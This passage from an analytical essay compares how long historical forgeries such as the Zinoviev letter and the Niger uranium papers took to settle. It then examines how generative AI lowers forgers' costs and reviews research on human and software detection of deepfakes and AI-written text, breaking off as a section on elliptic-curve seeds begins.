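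Wilson asked Congress for war on 2 April, and Congress declared it on 6 April, by which time German submarines had sunk several more American ships. The telegram's authenticity had been settled a month earlier. According to the National Security Agency article, it is "very probable" that something else would eventually have brought the United States into the war, but the telegram greatly sped up its entry.

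### The Zinoviev letter, 1924

Britain's first Labour government, led by Ramsay MacDonald, lost a confidence vote on 8 October 1924 and faced an election on the 29th. It had negotiated treaties with Soviet Russia that included a loan guarantee, and its opponents accused it of taking orders from communists. On 25 October, four days before the election, the *Daily Mail* published a letter under the headline "Civil War Plot by Socialists' Masters".

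The letter was dated 15 September and carried the name of Grigori Zinoviev, head of the Communist International (Comintern), the Soviet organisation for spreading revolution abroad. It urged British Communists to get the treaties ratified and to step up propaganda in the armed forces. London had only an English text, sent by British intelligence officers in Riga, Latvia. Alistair Lexden (2024), a historian and Conservative peer, writes that nobody anywhere ever saw the letter itself.

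The Foreign Office had received the text by 10 October, more than two weeks before the *Mail* printed it, and was preparing a protest to Moscow. On 24 October officials learned that the press had a copy and would publish it the next morning, so they released the letter with their protest. The *Mail* and its readers took the release as official confirmation.

Lexden writes that a former officer of MI5, the domestic security service, had alerted Conservative headquarters to the letter and obtained a promise of a £10,000 reward. As with Parnell's letter, the people who held the document could choose when to make it public.

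On 26 October the Trades Union Congress received a telegram from Zinoviev calling the letter a crude forgery. His denial, like Parnell's, was weak evidence. Christian Rakovsky, the Soviet representative in London, made the better objection that the heading got the Comintern's name wrong and that Zinoviev's title was also wrong. British intelligence had been collecting Comintern letters for years and could have compared this one with them in the four days left.

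MacDonald's ministers looked into the letter on 4 November, after they had lost the election. Their report, in The National Archives' *Cabinet committee statement on the authenticity of the Zinoviev letter* (1924), found it "impossible on the evidence before us to come to a positive conclusion". Neither they nor any official in the departments concerned had seen the original. They also declined to hear two British Communists who had asked to speak, Albert Inkpin and Arthur MacManus, though MacManus was named on the letter as a signatory.

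The new Conservative prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, appointed another committee, which met on 17 November. It told the Cabinet there was no doubt that the letter was authentic. The government had changed, but little new evidence had emerged in two weeks. The committee reported orally, which made its reasoning harder for others to examine.

Some of the supporting evidence was also weaker than it looked. The intelligence service had assured the Foreign Office that an informant among the British Communists had confirmed the letter's arrival, but historians later found that his original report did not mention any letter from Moscow.

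A delegation from the Trades Union Congress investigated in Moscow and telegraphed on 26 November that it was "absolutely satisfied" the letter was a forgery. According to documents listed in the University of Warwick's *Russia and the British voter*, the government refused in May 1925 to let its officials help the labour movement investigate, calling the request "wholly without precedent". The delegation published its report on 18 May, and *The Times* dismissed its conclusion the next day. Conservatives had found the letter authentic, trade unionists had found it forged, and MacDonald's committee would not commit itself, though it had good reason to want a forgery.

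Officials investigated again in the late 1960s but did not end the argument. In 1998 Labour foreign secretary Robin Cook asked the Foreign Office's chief historian, Gill Bennett, to review all the relevant British files, and the Russian government opened its archives too. The resulting official study, *A most extraordinary and mysterious business*, appeared in 1999. Lexden quotes its conclusion that the letter was unlikely to be genuine. A White Russian agent, Ivan Pokrovsky, may well have forged it, and British intelligence officials in Riga may have known or even helped.

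Who forged the letter is still an open question. Bennett writes in her centenary essay, *The enduring mystery of the Zinoviev Letter* (Engelsberg Ideas), that nobody has found conclusive evidence and that nobody is likely to establish the truth now. The letter's authenticity took about 74 years to settle. Few informed people still defend it as authentic, and Lexden, whose party gained by it, calls it a forgery without hesitation.

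The missing original explains much of this. A file at The National Archives holds a copy of the letter alongside a parliamentary question asking the Foreign Office to search for the original. Without the original, nobody could examine the signature, paper or typing. Ministers in 1924 read an English translation, so they could not judge the Russian either. There may never have been an original, if the forger supplied only a text.

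Bennett does not think the letter decided the election. The Conservatives had split over free trade in 1923 but had since reunited and reorganised, and in her view they "were always going to win". Labour lost 40 seats but gained a million votes. The Conservatives won 412 of the 615 seats mainly because the Liberals collapsed, losing 118. Lexden thinks the letter helped push nervous Liberals towards the Conservatives, which is plausible, and it may have increased the majority. But other parties would have had to take 105 of those 412 seats to deprive the Conservatives of a majority. MacDonald was furious about the use of the letter but did not blame it for his defeat.

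### The Niger uranium papers, 2002 to 2003

In 2002 the American and British governments argued that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. Part of their evidence was a report that Niger, in West Africa, had agreed to sell Iraq 500 tons of uranium oxide, which can be processed for use in bombs. The report came from a foreign intelligence service and was based on about half a dozen letters between officials of Niger and Iraq.

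In April 2003 the CIA wrote a chronology of the affair for Congress, now public with a summary as the Office of the Vice President's *CIA Paper on Purported Iraq-Niger Uranium Deal*. The agency had noted as early as February 2002 that its information on the deal came from a single foreign service and lacked crucial details. The British government stated in a dossier published on 24 September 2002 that Iraq had sought uranium from Africa. When the CIA raised doubts, the British replied that they had other evidence but, according to the CIA, did not share it.

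The papers themselves reached the American embassy in Rome on 9 October 2002. An Italian journalist handed over copies and said her source wanted 15,000 euros for them. The embassy showed them to the CIA, which did not keep copies because the embassy was already sending a set to the State Department. On 15 October the State Department's intelligence bureau told the CIA that it doubted the deal and offered to bring copies to a meeting the next day. Nobody delivered them, and the CIA did not press for them.

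The papers then sat for three months. On 12 and 13 January 2003 the State Department's analysts wrote to the CIA with concerns that the papers were forgeries. A CIA officer discovered only then that the agency had no copy. On 17 January the CIA, still without a translation, described reports of Iraqi attempts to buy uranium as "another sign" that Iraq was rebuilding its programme. On 28 January President George W. Bush told Congress in the State of the Union address that the British government had learned of Iraqi attempts to buy uranium in Africa.

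The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body inspecting Iraq's nuclear sites, had been asking for the papers since September, according to the journalist Seymour Hersh in Prospect's *Niger, lies and uranium* (2003). On 4 February the CIA sent copies to the American missions that dealt with the inspectors, with a note allowing the missions to give the inspectors "the information". The missions took this to include the documents themselves.

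According to Hersh, the inspectors' team under Jacques Baute needed only a few hours to see that the papers were fakes. A letter from October 2000 had the signature of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989. The president's signature was an obvious imitation. An IAEA official told Hersh that anyone using Google could have found some of the mistakes.

The formal verdict took longer. The IAEA gave its analysis to the Americans on 3 March, four weeks after receiving the papers. *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, the statement IAEA head Mohamed ElBaradei made to the Security Council on 7 March, described the work behind it. Inspectors had questioned both governments, compared the papers with authentic correspondence from Niger and consulted outside experts. "A few hours" is therefore a fair measure of the time it took to see the problem, but not to prepare a verdict for the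 Security Council.

The CIA did not receive translations from the State Department until 7 February, after it had already sent the papers to the inspectors. The chronology attributes the agency's failure to spot the forgery to the loss of "errors in format and grammar" in translation. This is plausible for some of the errors, since a translator usually turns bad French into good English and a typed translation does not reproduce a letterhead. But the foreign minister's name and the date would have been just as wrong in English. The CIA could also have read the untranslated papers in October if it had accepted the copies on offer.

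Other reports had seemed to support the story. In November 2002 a French official told the Americans that France had information about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger, and indicated that his colleagues believed it. In March 2003 Baute reported that the French had relied on the same papers and now seemed embarrassed. Since both governments were relying on the same forgery, France's belief had added almost nothing to the likelihood ratio. Two informants claimed in another report that uranium for Iraq was in barrels at the port of Cotonou in Benin. An American attaché examined the warehouses in February and found cotton.

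On 11 March the CIA told policymakers, in *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003), that it did not dispute the IAEA's conclusion. That was about five months after the papers reached the Rome embassy. Inspections stopped on 17 March, and the invasion began on the 20th.

The IAEA acknowledged in its *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) that exposing the papers did not prove Iraq had never looked for uranium. But ElBaradei had told the Council that inspectors had found no sign that Iraq had tried to import uranium since 1990. This finding mattered more than the forgery because it addressed whether Iraq had sought uranium.

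### The Qatar News Agency hack, 2017

Just after midnight on 24 May 2017, a report appeared on the website of Qatar's state news agency. It attributed remarks to the emir, Sheikh Tamim bin Hamad Al Thani, at a military ceremony. According to a Washington Post article reprinted in The Independent as *UAE hacked Qatari government sites, sparking regional upheaval*, the emir supposedly called Iran an "Islamic power" and praised Hamas, the Palestinian armed group. These remarks were highly provocative to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which already distrusted Qatar.

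The remarks seemed to have excellent provenance because they were on the government's own site. Forgers in the ancient archives Duranti describes had used a similar trick.

Qatar denied the remarks and alerted broadcasters across the region within 45 minutes, according to its Government Communications Office's *Statement by GCO Director in response to NBC News*. It needed nearly four hours to regain control of the website, according to *An Official Source at the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2017), a Qatari statement of the same day.

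Saudi and Emirati outlets kept repeating the remarks after the denial. They also cast doubt on the hacking story, as The New Arab's *FBI aiding Qatar in 'fake news' hacking probe* describes. Their doubt would have been reasonable for a few hours, because a government that regretted its ruler's remarks might well claim that someone had hacked its site. But the emir had supposedly made the remarks at a public ceremony, so journalists could have asked people who were there.

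*US investigators helping Qatar probe alleged news agency website hacking* (Reuters, 2017) reported that American investigators were in Qatar by 3 June to help examine the hack. Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Bahrain and Egypt cut relations with Qatar on 5 June without waiting for the findings, and the neighbouring states among them closed their land, sea and air routes to it. Two days later Qatar released preliminary results in its *Ministry of the Interior Statement on Piracy Crime on Qatar News Agency* (2017). Its investigators had found that hackers installed a file on the agency's system in April and used it to post the remarks in May.

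Who was behind the hack is a separate dispute. Early press reports blamed Russian hackers. In July unnamed American intelligence officials told the Washington Post that senior members of the UAE government had discussed the plan on 23 May, the day before the remarks appeared. The officials did not know whether the UAE had carried out the hack itself or paid someone else to do it. Qatar also pointed to a rise in visits to the agency's website from the UAE in the hour before the false report appeared.

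The UAE denied any involvement. Its minister of state for foreign affairs, Anwar Gargash, called the Post's story "not true, purely not true", a quotation The National used as its headline. The ambassador in Washington, Yousef al-Otaiba, said his country had no role in the "alleged" hacking, then turned to what he called Qatar's real behaviour, its support for extremists. The Post's sources were anonymous and published none of their evidence, so outsiders cannot check the accusation, but they have much less reason to doubt that the remarks were false.

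The four states lifted the blockade in January 2021. They and Qatar never published an agreed account of what happened on 24 May, so by a strict definition this dispute has no settlement time.

### Slow experts or missing access

Experts mostly worked quickly in these crises, though slow expert work may make a verdict arrive too late. Bell and the Admiralty official decoded the telegram in a morning. Baute's team recognized the Niger papers as forgeries within hours and reached a formal verdict in four weeks, after the papers had already spent almost four months in American hands. Qatar issued a denial in less than an hour, and its investigators had a technical account of the hack in two weeks.

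Delays happened more often because people lacked access to the evidence, or could have checked it and chose not to. Nobody in London had the original Zinoviev letter, so more experts would have had little to examine. MacDonald's committee could still have heard from MacManus, and Baldwin's government could have let officials help the trade unionists. The CIA could have obtained the Niger papers in October if it had accepted a colleague's offer. The states that blockaded Qatar could have waited for the investigators who were already in Doha.

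The CIA's own chronology makes its failure look more like carelessness than bad faith. But a former senior intelligence official told Hersh that some people at the CIA knew the papers were fraudulent and kept quiet. The chronology neither proves nor rules this out. It does show that a few State Department officials had serious doubts two weeks before the State of the Union address, and that the claim was included anyway.

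There is sometimes good reason to withhold access. If Britain had opened Room 40's files to sceptical senators in 1917, it would have settled the argument about the telegram but lost its best source on Germany. Lansing's request that an American official decode the telegram was a sensible compromise, because it let someone other than the British take part in the check while keeping the method secret. The check persuaded much of Congress, but because Zimmermann admitted the next day that the telegram was genuine, it is impossible to say how well the check would have worked alone.

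Expert examination is not always fast enough. The Niger papers were crude, and a careful forger who had looked up the foreign minister's name might have kept Baute's team busy for weeks. Finding the forger can also take far longer than detecting the forgery. Bennett had access to almost everything and still could not prove who wrote the Zinoviev letter. And when the deadline is minutes away, as in the false American missile warning of 1979, even a few hours is far too long. For deadlines of days or weeks, though, these crises suggest that getting the item to a competent examiner matters more than speeding up the examination.

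### Causes and pretexts

A faster verdict on a document's authenticity can only change a decision that depends on the document. A document causes a decision if the people deciding would have acted differently had they known the truth about it. It is a pretext if they used it as a justification but would have done the same anyway. Some documents fall between these two, changing the timing of a decision or winning it extra support.

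We can't know what would have been decided without the document, but what people wanted before it appeared offers some evidence. Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Bahrain had been quarrelling with Qatar for years. In 2013 they accused it of sheltering their dissidents, supporting the Muslim Brotherhood and using its media against them, and a 2014 agreement changed little. Their demands in June 2017 included closing the broadcaster Al Jazeera, an old grievance that a correction on a news website would not have resolved. Qatar argues that the demands drew on the invented remarks. The earlier quarrel makes that unlikely, but it supports Qatar's broader charge that the remarks were a pretext.

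Saudi and Emirati media kept broadcasting the emir's supposed remarks after the denial. If the American officials were right about the UAE, its leaders already knew that the remarks were false and could have learned nothing from an investigation. The other three governments may have believed the report at first, but they too acted after the denial and before the inquiry had finished.

Iraq is harder to classify. The invasion went ahead thirteen days after ElBaradei exposed the papers. Asked about the forgery in an interview, Secretary of State Colin Powell replied, "If that issue is resolved, that issue is resolved." In its chronology, the CIA insisted that uranium purchases had not been essential to its judgement about Iraq's nuclear programme. It had an interest in saying so by then, but its officials had also left the purchases out of more than a dozen briefings to Congress the previous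 autumn. Baute (2004), in *Timeline Iraq*, recalled that some people thought war or peace depended on the inspectors, although the inspectors knew the decision was not theirs.

The papers may have mattered more to the people whose support the administration needed. Hersh reported that the CIA's director, George Tenet, and Powell both used the Niger story in closed Senate briefings in late September 2002 and that it helped to win over Democrats. The CIA denied that Tenet had done so. The House of Representatives authorised the use of force on 10 October by 296 votes to 133, one day after the papers reached the embassy in Rome. Eighty-two members would have had to switch sides to defeat the resolution, which seems far too many for one doubtful report to have swayed. But an examination of the papers in October would probably have kept the sentence about uranium out of the State of the Union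 address. Tenet said in July 2003 that the sentence should never have been included.

In 1924 Conservative headquarters and the *Mail* used the letter against Labour, but voters decided the election. Headquarters and the paper wanted Labour out whatever Zinoviev had written, while an undecided voter could have seen the letter as a real reason to vote Conservative. Convincing proof before polling day on 29 October that the letter was forged might therefore have changed some votes and perhaps some seats, though probably not which party governed.

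Of the four cases, the Zimmermann telegram comes closest to having caused the decision. Wilson had resisted war even after the submarine campaign began, and his government made an effort to check the telegram before relying on it heavily. Proof that it was a British forgery would have damaged the case for war and perhaps delayed American entry. But the telegram was authentic and was confirmed in time, so an earlier verdict would have changed almost nothing.

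| Case | Decision deadline | Settlement time | What settled it | Would an earlier verdict have changed the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zimmermann telegram, published 1 March 1917 (authentic) | 6 April 1917, declaration of war | 2 days | Zimmermann's own admission | No; the verdict came a month before the decision |
| Zinoviev letter, published 25 October 1924 (almost certainly forged) | 29 October 1924, general election | About 74 years; authorship still open | Bennett's study of the British files, with Russian archives open | Perhaps some seats, but probably not the winner |
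| Niger papers, in American hands from 9 October 2002 (forged) | 28 January 2003, State of the Union address; 20 March 2003, invasion | About 5 months | The IAEA's comparison with authentic Niger correspondence | Probably the sentence in the speech; probably not the invasion |
| Emir of Qatar's remarks, posted 24 May 2017 (invented) | 5 June 2017, blockade; the blockading states chose the date | None between the parties | No agreed account, although technical evidence and American officials supported Qatar | Almost certainly not |

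## What generative AI makes cheap for a forger, and how well fakes are detected

One of the forged Niger letters carried the signature of a foreign minister who had left office eleven years earlier. Today a forger could ask a language model to check the letter, and the model would probably catch that mistake. It could also correct the French and imitate the style of authentic letters from Niger. But it could not put a copy in the files of Niger's foreign ministry, where the inspectors would eventually look for one.

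A forger has to imitate someone's voice or style, produce the item, avoid anachronisms, invent records that support it, and place it where the right people will find it. AI has made some of these tasks almost effortless but has barely changed others.

### The forger's costs

Imitating a voice once took a gifted mimic. Zhang, Li and colleagues note in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) that the speech model VALL-E can copy a voice from three seconds of recorded speech. Most heads of government and many generals have hours of recorded speech online. Software that identifies people by voice does not reliably catch the copies, with error rates of up to 23% against good synthetic speech.

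Written style is about as easy to copy. A forger can give a language model a person's speeches and published letters and ask for another letter in the same style. Zhang and colleagues list a price of $2.50 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to read a million tokens, or word fragments. A thousand pages come to roughly 700,000 tokens, so reading them would cost less than two dollars. But the model can only copy what it has read, and a minister's private notes to an ally may contain nicknames and running jokes that never appear in the speeches.

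A forger can now produce a picture or a text in seconds or minutes. Putting a real person's face into existing footage takes more work. Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues (2026), in *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media*, describe the usual stages. The forger collects images of the target in varied poses and lighting, aligns the faces, adapts a model to them, and generates frames that are consistent over time. The forger then blends the new face into the picture and compresses the file again, which hides many of the traces an examiner would look for. Models that make a whole video from a written description let a forger skip most of these stages. These tools don't help reproduce old paper, ink or the type of a worn typewriter, so a forger still has a problem if the recipient insists on seeing a paper original.

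AI can help a forger avoid anachronisms when it has the relevant information. A model trained on millions of books and news reports can usually identify who held an office in a given year, or whether a word was in use. But the forged Rountree circular of 1958 had the wrong form and number, and the correct ones were in the State Department's own files. A model without access to those files could not have corrected the circular, and might have invented another plausible but wrong number.

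A forger used to have to fake each supporting record separately, which took a lot of work. A language model can write a memo, the emails arranging a meeting, the minutes and an angry reply, all from one outline. Ferrara also warns of manufactured witnesses, invented people whose accounts look consistent over time and across several platforms. However, a forger who starts today can't easily give such a witness ten years of posts on a platform that adds the dates itself.

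Planting a forgery where people will believe it is still hard, because it often requires access to somebody else's system. The hackers in the Qatar case had to break into the state news agency's website. Zhang and colleagues point out that a message sent from a hijacked email account and written in its owner's style passes the technical checks on the sender. AI agents can now search software for weaknesses, so break-ins are probably getting easier. But breaking into one system does not change the copies in others. In 1917 the American government could get the coded Zimmermann telegram from the telegraph company, so a British forger would have had to plant a copy there as well.

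### Fakes that support each other

In January 2024 an employee of a company in Hong Kong transferred about HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) after a video call in which every other participant was a deepfake. The employee had first received an email about a confidential transaction, and the call appeared to include the chief financial officer and several colleagues. Fraudsters made the deepfakes from public video and voice recordings, according to the police account that Ferrara summarises.

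The email, the faces, the voices and the colleagues' apparent agreement all gave the employee reason to believe the same thing. Together they would have been strong evidence if they had come from separate sources, but the fraudsters had made all of them, so their consistency showed only that the fraudsters had avoided contradicting themselves.

The same is true of documents. If one person generates ten documents from one outline, they will nearly always agree. Authentic documents usually agree too, so consistency does little to show whether a set is authentic (its likelihood ratio is close to 1). Perfect agreement may even be slightly suspicious, since real offices make mistakes. Ficker, for example, found contradictory dates in authentic royal charters.

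A record outside the set is much more useful than ten more emails from the forger, which would add almost no evidence. Suppose a leaked memo describes a visitor to a ministry on a certain Tuesday, and the forger has no access to the ministry's visitor log. An authentic memo might match the log 19 times in 20, while a forger's guess might match it one time in 20. A match then makes authenticity 19 times more likely relative to forgery, and a mismatch makes forgery 19 times more likely relative to authenticity. Matches with two unrelated records of this kind would make authenticity 361 times more likely relative to forgery.

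Ferrara is right that such manufactured surroundings are "difficult to falsify from within", but the target can often check through an outside channel. The Hong Kong employee could have hung up and called the finance chief on a known number. Ashraf (2026), in *Synthetic Trust Attacks*, found no record that the employee tried this. Ashraf explains that the fraud discouraged it because the supposed transaction was secret, and interrupting a meeting of senior colleagues to check who they were would have seemed unprofessional. Ashraf also predicts that as more companies require these callbacks, fraudsters will try to intercept them and answer in a cloned voice, which would mean the call was no longer an independent check.

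### The food delivery whistleblower

On 2 January 2026 someone claiming to be a software engineer posted an anonymous confession on Reddit. The poster alleged that an unnamed food delivery company gave its drivers a "desperation score" and kept better-paid orders from those who seemed desperate for work. The post received 86,000 upvotes, and a screenshot of it on X had more than 36 million views. According to Engadget's *Viral Reddit post critical of food delivery apps may have been AI-generated*, Tony Xu, the head of the delivery company DoorDash, denied on 3 January that the post described his company.

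Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, asked the poster for proof. In *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*, he describes receiving a photograph of an Uber Eats employee badge and, the next morning, an 18-page report marked "Confidential". The report supposedly came from Uber's "Marketplace Dynamics Group" and explained the system behind the score with charts, diagrams and formulas. Newton could not follow all of the mathematics and at first believed the report was real.

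The badge gave the clearest evidence. Newton uploaded the image to Gemini, Google's AI model, which found a hidden watermark showing that Google's software had made or edited most or all of it. The report was suspicious because it supported every accusation in the Reddit post. It also included a long passage on evading regulators, which didn't belong in a technical paper on matching drivers with orders. A former engineer at a ridesharing company told Newton that such companies write narrow reports on single experiments and don't put sinister plans in writing.

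The poster had also misspelled words in chat but not in the original post, and could not suggest a colleague for Newton to talk to. When Newton asked for a name and a LinkedIn profile, the poster said goodbye and later deleted the account.

Exposing the hoax took about three days. Newton's article was online by 5 January, when hapticpaper's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit* (2026) summarized it. Opinion took longer to settle, and on 6 January Fortune (2026) still described the post's legitimacy as "up for debate". Four days after the post, The Verge judged its text "probably AI-generated", as quoted in Pixel Envy's *A Viral Reddit Post About Food Delivery Apps Was an A.I. Scam*. By then, some news outlets had lent the accusations credibility, according to Jones's *AI-generated Reddit post shows challenges in detecting fact from fiction* (2026).

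Newton's watermark test worked on the badge only because the poster had used an image generator that leaves a watermark. The request for a name and a colleague would still have worked without one, because the poster had no real job at Uber. Uber could also have checked whether the group named on the report existed, but readers would have had to take the company's word for the answer. Uber Eats and DoorDash both denied the accusations, but their denials were weak evidence that the accusations were false.

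The hoax took much more work to check than to make. Newton estimates that AI can now produce such a report within minutes and such a badge within seconds. In the past, the report would have seemed credible largely because few people would have spent days inventing 18 technical pages to trick one reporter. The poster also tried to hurry Newton by telling him that other reporters already had the document.

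### People do little better than chance

Most people are not very good at recognising fake videos. For *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), Xue, Qian and colleagues recruited 973 American adults in November 2025 and showed each of them 18 short, silent videos of everyday scenes. Half were real, and the rest were generated with Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. Participants classified 62.5% correctly, where guessing would give 50%. On average, they predicted their own scores well but ranked themselves about 13 percentile points too high relative to other people. Participants who were too certain of their judgements were also more inclined to call videos human-made and more willing to share them.

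Other studies have found similar results. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026) showed 36 clips to 87 people, who got 60% right and often mistook real footage of nature for AI-generated video. A 2025 Microsoft study of still images, which Zhang and colleagues cite, found 62% accuracy. Ashraf cites a meta-analysis of deepfake studies that puts overall accuracy at about 55.5%.

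*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested people on the clips most like those in a real crisis, which showed wars, disasters and public emergencies. The reviewers recognised 68.6% of the fakes from open-source generators, which anyone can download, but only 52.9% of those from closed commercial ones, and 40.7% of those from Seedance 2.0, one of the closed generators. All five reviewers judged the same 633 generated videos to be real. If a viewer caught 60% of fakes and wrongly called a quarter of real clips fake, their verdict of "fake" would have a likelihood ratio of 2.4, which would raise the probability of forgery from 50% to only 71%.

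Xue's and Liang's teams both removed the sound from their clips, so their results don't cover cloned voices. Their viewers also had only the clip to judge by, while a journalist or an intelligence analyst can ask who filmed it and whether anyone else filmed the same event.

### Detectors outside the laboratory

Detection software performs much better on standard test sets than on deepfakes from the real world. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?* that detectors with 99% accuracy on a widely used laboratory set fell to 68.2% on real-world deepfakes. One reason is that 82% of existing test sets rely on forgery methods more than three years old. Another is that people who share videos add subtitles, stickers and filters, which cover up traces of the forgery.

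*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) tested detectors on fakes that circulated in 2024, including 45 hours of video and 56.5 hours of audio from 88 websites. It measured AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine item, which is 50% for random guessing. The AUROC of open-source detectors was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on earlier test sets. Commercial detectors did better, but professional forensic analysts were more accurate.

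No commercial system reached 90% accuracy on that material, according to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026). Open-source detectors did poorly partly because they were badly tuned. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (2025), Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung adjusted a simple open-source detector and raised its accuracy to 81%, just below the best commercial score of 82%.

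Liang and colleagues tested detectors on a harder set of fake crisis videos. They gave nine video generators the opening frames and descriptions of 1,830 real clips, and obtained 16,056 fakes that begin like real footage. A forger might do something similar with a news photograph. Seven conventional detectors had scored AUROCs of 68% to 99% on earlier sets, but on these videos their average AUROC was between 44% and 57%, depending on the generator.

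When Liang's team set the detectors to flag 5% of the real clips, the detectors flagged on average only 2.8% to 7.5% of the fakes. A fake was therefore about 0.6 to 1.5 times as likely to be flagged as a real clip, which makes a flag nearly worthless as evidence. When the team simulated the effects of reposting a video, the share of fakes caught by detectors specially trained on AI video fell from 46.0% to 1.4%.

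Training detectors on newer fakes helps. Yang and colleagues gained about ten percentage points by training on their own collection. But the gain may not last, because the next generator will leave different traces.

False alarms on genuine footage are easy to overlook when a test set contains few genuine items. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, tested detectors on political images and videos that had really circulated, mostly in the United States. Of their 173 videos, 141 were fake and only 32 genuine, so a program that called everything fake would have been right 82% of the time. That is better than any of the commercial video detectors managed. The accuracy and miss rates they report imply these counts:

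| Tool | Accuracy | Fakes caught, of 141 | Genuine videos wrongly flagged, of 32 | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI or Not (commercial detector) | 75% | 117 | 19 | 1.4 |
| Hive Moderation (commercial detector) | 45% | 48 | 3 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI's general-purpose model) | 69% | 89 | 2 | 10 |
| Calling every video fake | 82% | 141 | 32 | 1 |

Ranking these tools by accuracy almost reverses their ranking by how strongly a flag indicates a fake. AI or Not caught most of the fakes but wrongly flagged more than half of the genuine videos, so a government that used it to check footage of an attack could easily dismiss a real one. The ratios are rough because the sample of 32 is small. One more false alarm would have cut GPT-5's ratio from 10 to about 7.

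Images were easier to classify. The best commercial tool, Reality Defender, classified about 93.5% of them correctly, though its figures imply that it flagged four of 32 genuine images as fake.

GPT-5's result may also overstate how well it would do on material nobody has checked yet, such as a video that appeared an hour ago. Lin and colleagues suggest that paid general-purpose models do well partly because they can search online. Fact-checkers or news organisations had already investigated everything in the test set, so a model could sometimes have found the answer that way.

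### A limit on judging the item alone

Some of these failures come from old training data, and better engineering may fix them. But *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) proved that detection also has a limit that no engineering can remove. The paper is about text, but the mathematics applies to any kind of item.

The limit depends on the total variation distance, or TV, between two sources. Imagine listing every possible letter, with the probability that a minister would write it and the probability that a forger's model would produce it. TV is half the sum of the differences between the two probabilities. It is 0 if the two sources produce every letter equally often, and 1 if no letter could come from both. For any detector,

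AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

No group of letters can be more than TV more probable under one source than under the other. A detector that wrongly flags a share x of the genuine letters can therefore flag at most a share x + TV of the forged ones, up to a maximum of all of them. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the share of forgeries caught against the share of genuine letters wrongly flagged. For the highest possible curve, this area is (1 − TV)²/2 + TV(1 − TV) up to the point where the detector catches every forgery, plus TV for the rest. The sum is the formula above.

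With a TV of 0.2, the ceiling is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02, or 0.68, and a detector with a 5% false alarm rate can catch at most 25% of the forgeries. Catching 90% with a 1% false alarm rate requires a TV of at least 0.89, which means the two sources can hardly overlap.

The theorem does not show how large TV is. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that it shrinks as models improve, and admit that this is very hard to measure for real text. Their evidence comes from an artificial toy language and from versions of GPT-2, an early language model, whose output they first reduced to five broad categories of word fragment. The assumption is plausible, but a model can write better than most people in an easily recognised style, and TV would then stay large.

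There is evidence that a forger can deliberately make AI-written text harder to detect. When another model rephrased AI-written passages, the AUROC of a detector called DetectGPT fell from 96.5% to 59.8%. A detector trained by OpenAI held up much better. At a 1% false alarm rate, it caught about 92% of the rephrased passages, down from 100% before rephrasing.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that the limit looks much less severe when an examiner has many samples from the same source. Suppose a habit of phrasing appears in 60% of a model's sentences and 40% of a person's, a TV of 0.2. Someone who judges by one sentence will be right 60% of the time. Going by the majority of 25 independent sentences raises that to about 85%, and 101 sentences to about 98%. The number of samples needed grows roughly with 1/TV², so halving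 the distance means collecting four times as many.

This reply works well for a social media account with hundreds of posts, but it helps less in a crisis over one letter or a ten-second recording. The sentences of one letter are also not independent, since they share a subject and an occasion.

Later work has mostly added detail to both positions. *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts* (2026) shows that a detector needs more text when a larger share of its passages look human. *On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text* (2026) proves a bound on how much machine text can still differ from human text after repeated rewriting. One part of the bound shrinks with each round of rewriting, but another shrinks only as the rewriter learns from more human text. This may protect people who have published little, because a forger would have little of their writing to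 learn from.

*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) points out that the 2023 limit assumes a known pattern of human writing and that the reply assumes many samples. A teacher with one essay by an unfamiliar student has neither. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) illustrates the consequences with a 2023 study in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays that non-native speakers had written without AI. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of the essays. The rate fell to 11.6% after ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary, so AI assistance made the essays look more human to the detectors. Detectors built for one standardised exam have done far better, but many documents in international crises are translations or were written in the writer's second language.

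Even a perfect AI detector often couldn't establish whether a letter is authentic, because a minister's office may draft an authentic letter with a language model and a forger may type a fake one by hand. Schnell distinguishes between finding that a text resembles machine writing and showing that a particular person did or did not write it. To show the latter, an examiner would compare the letter with the minister's own letters, as Mabillon compared charters. The theorem also applies to that comparison, since the two sources can be the minister and a model trained to imitate the minister.

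As Schnell explains, the theorem limits only what anyone can learn from a particular observation, and an examiner can often gather more evidence from outside the item, for example by asking questions. Newton learned more by asking the poster for a colleague's name than by reading 18 pages of formulas.

Checking provenance can also make forgeries easier to detect. Suppose a forged memo and an authentic one are exactly alike, so that TV is 0 and no detector could do better than a coin toss. Suppose also that the ministry's mail server has a record of 95% of authentic memos, while a forger gets a false record into it 1% of the time. For the memo and the server record together, TV is 0.94, and the ceiling on AUROC rises from 0.5 to 0.998. A better language model would not lower that ceiling, because the forger would have to get into the server more often.

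## How AI helps to trace where an item came from

AI can also help people who check documents. In October 2026, an AI model traced the long-disputed origin of a few numbers that much of the internet's security depends on.

### The unexplained seeds

Cryptographers call these numbers seeds. They belong to elliptic-curve cryptography, which lets websites and software carry signatures that anyone can check. The curves in question have equations of the form

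y² = x³ − 3x + b (mod p)

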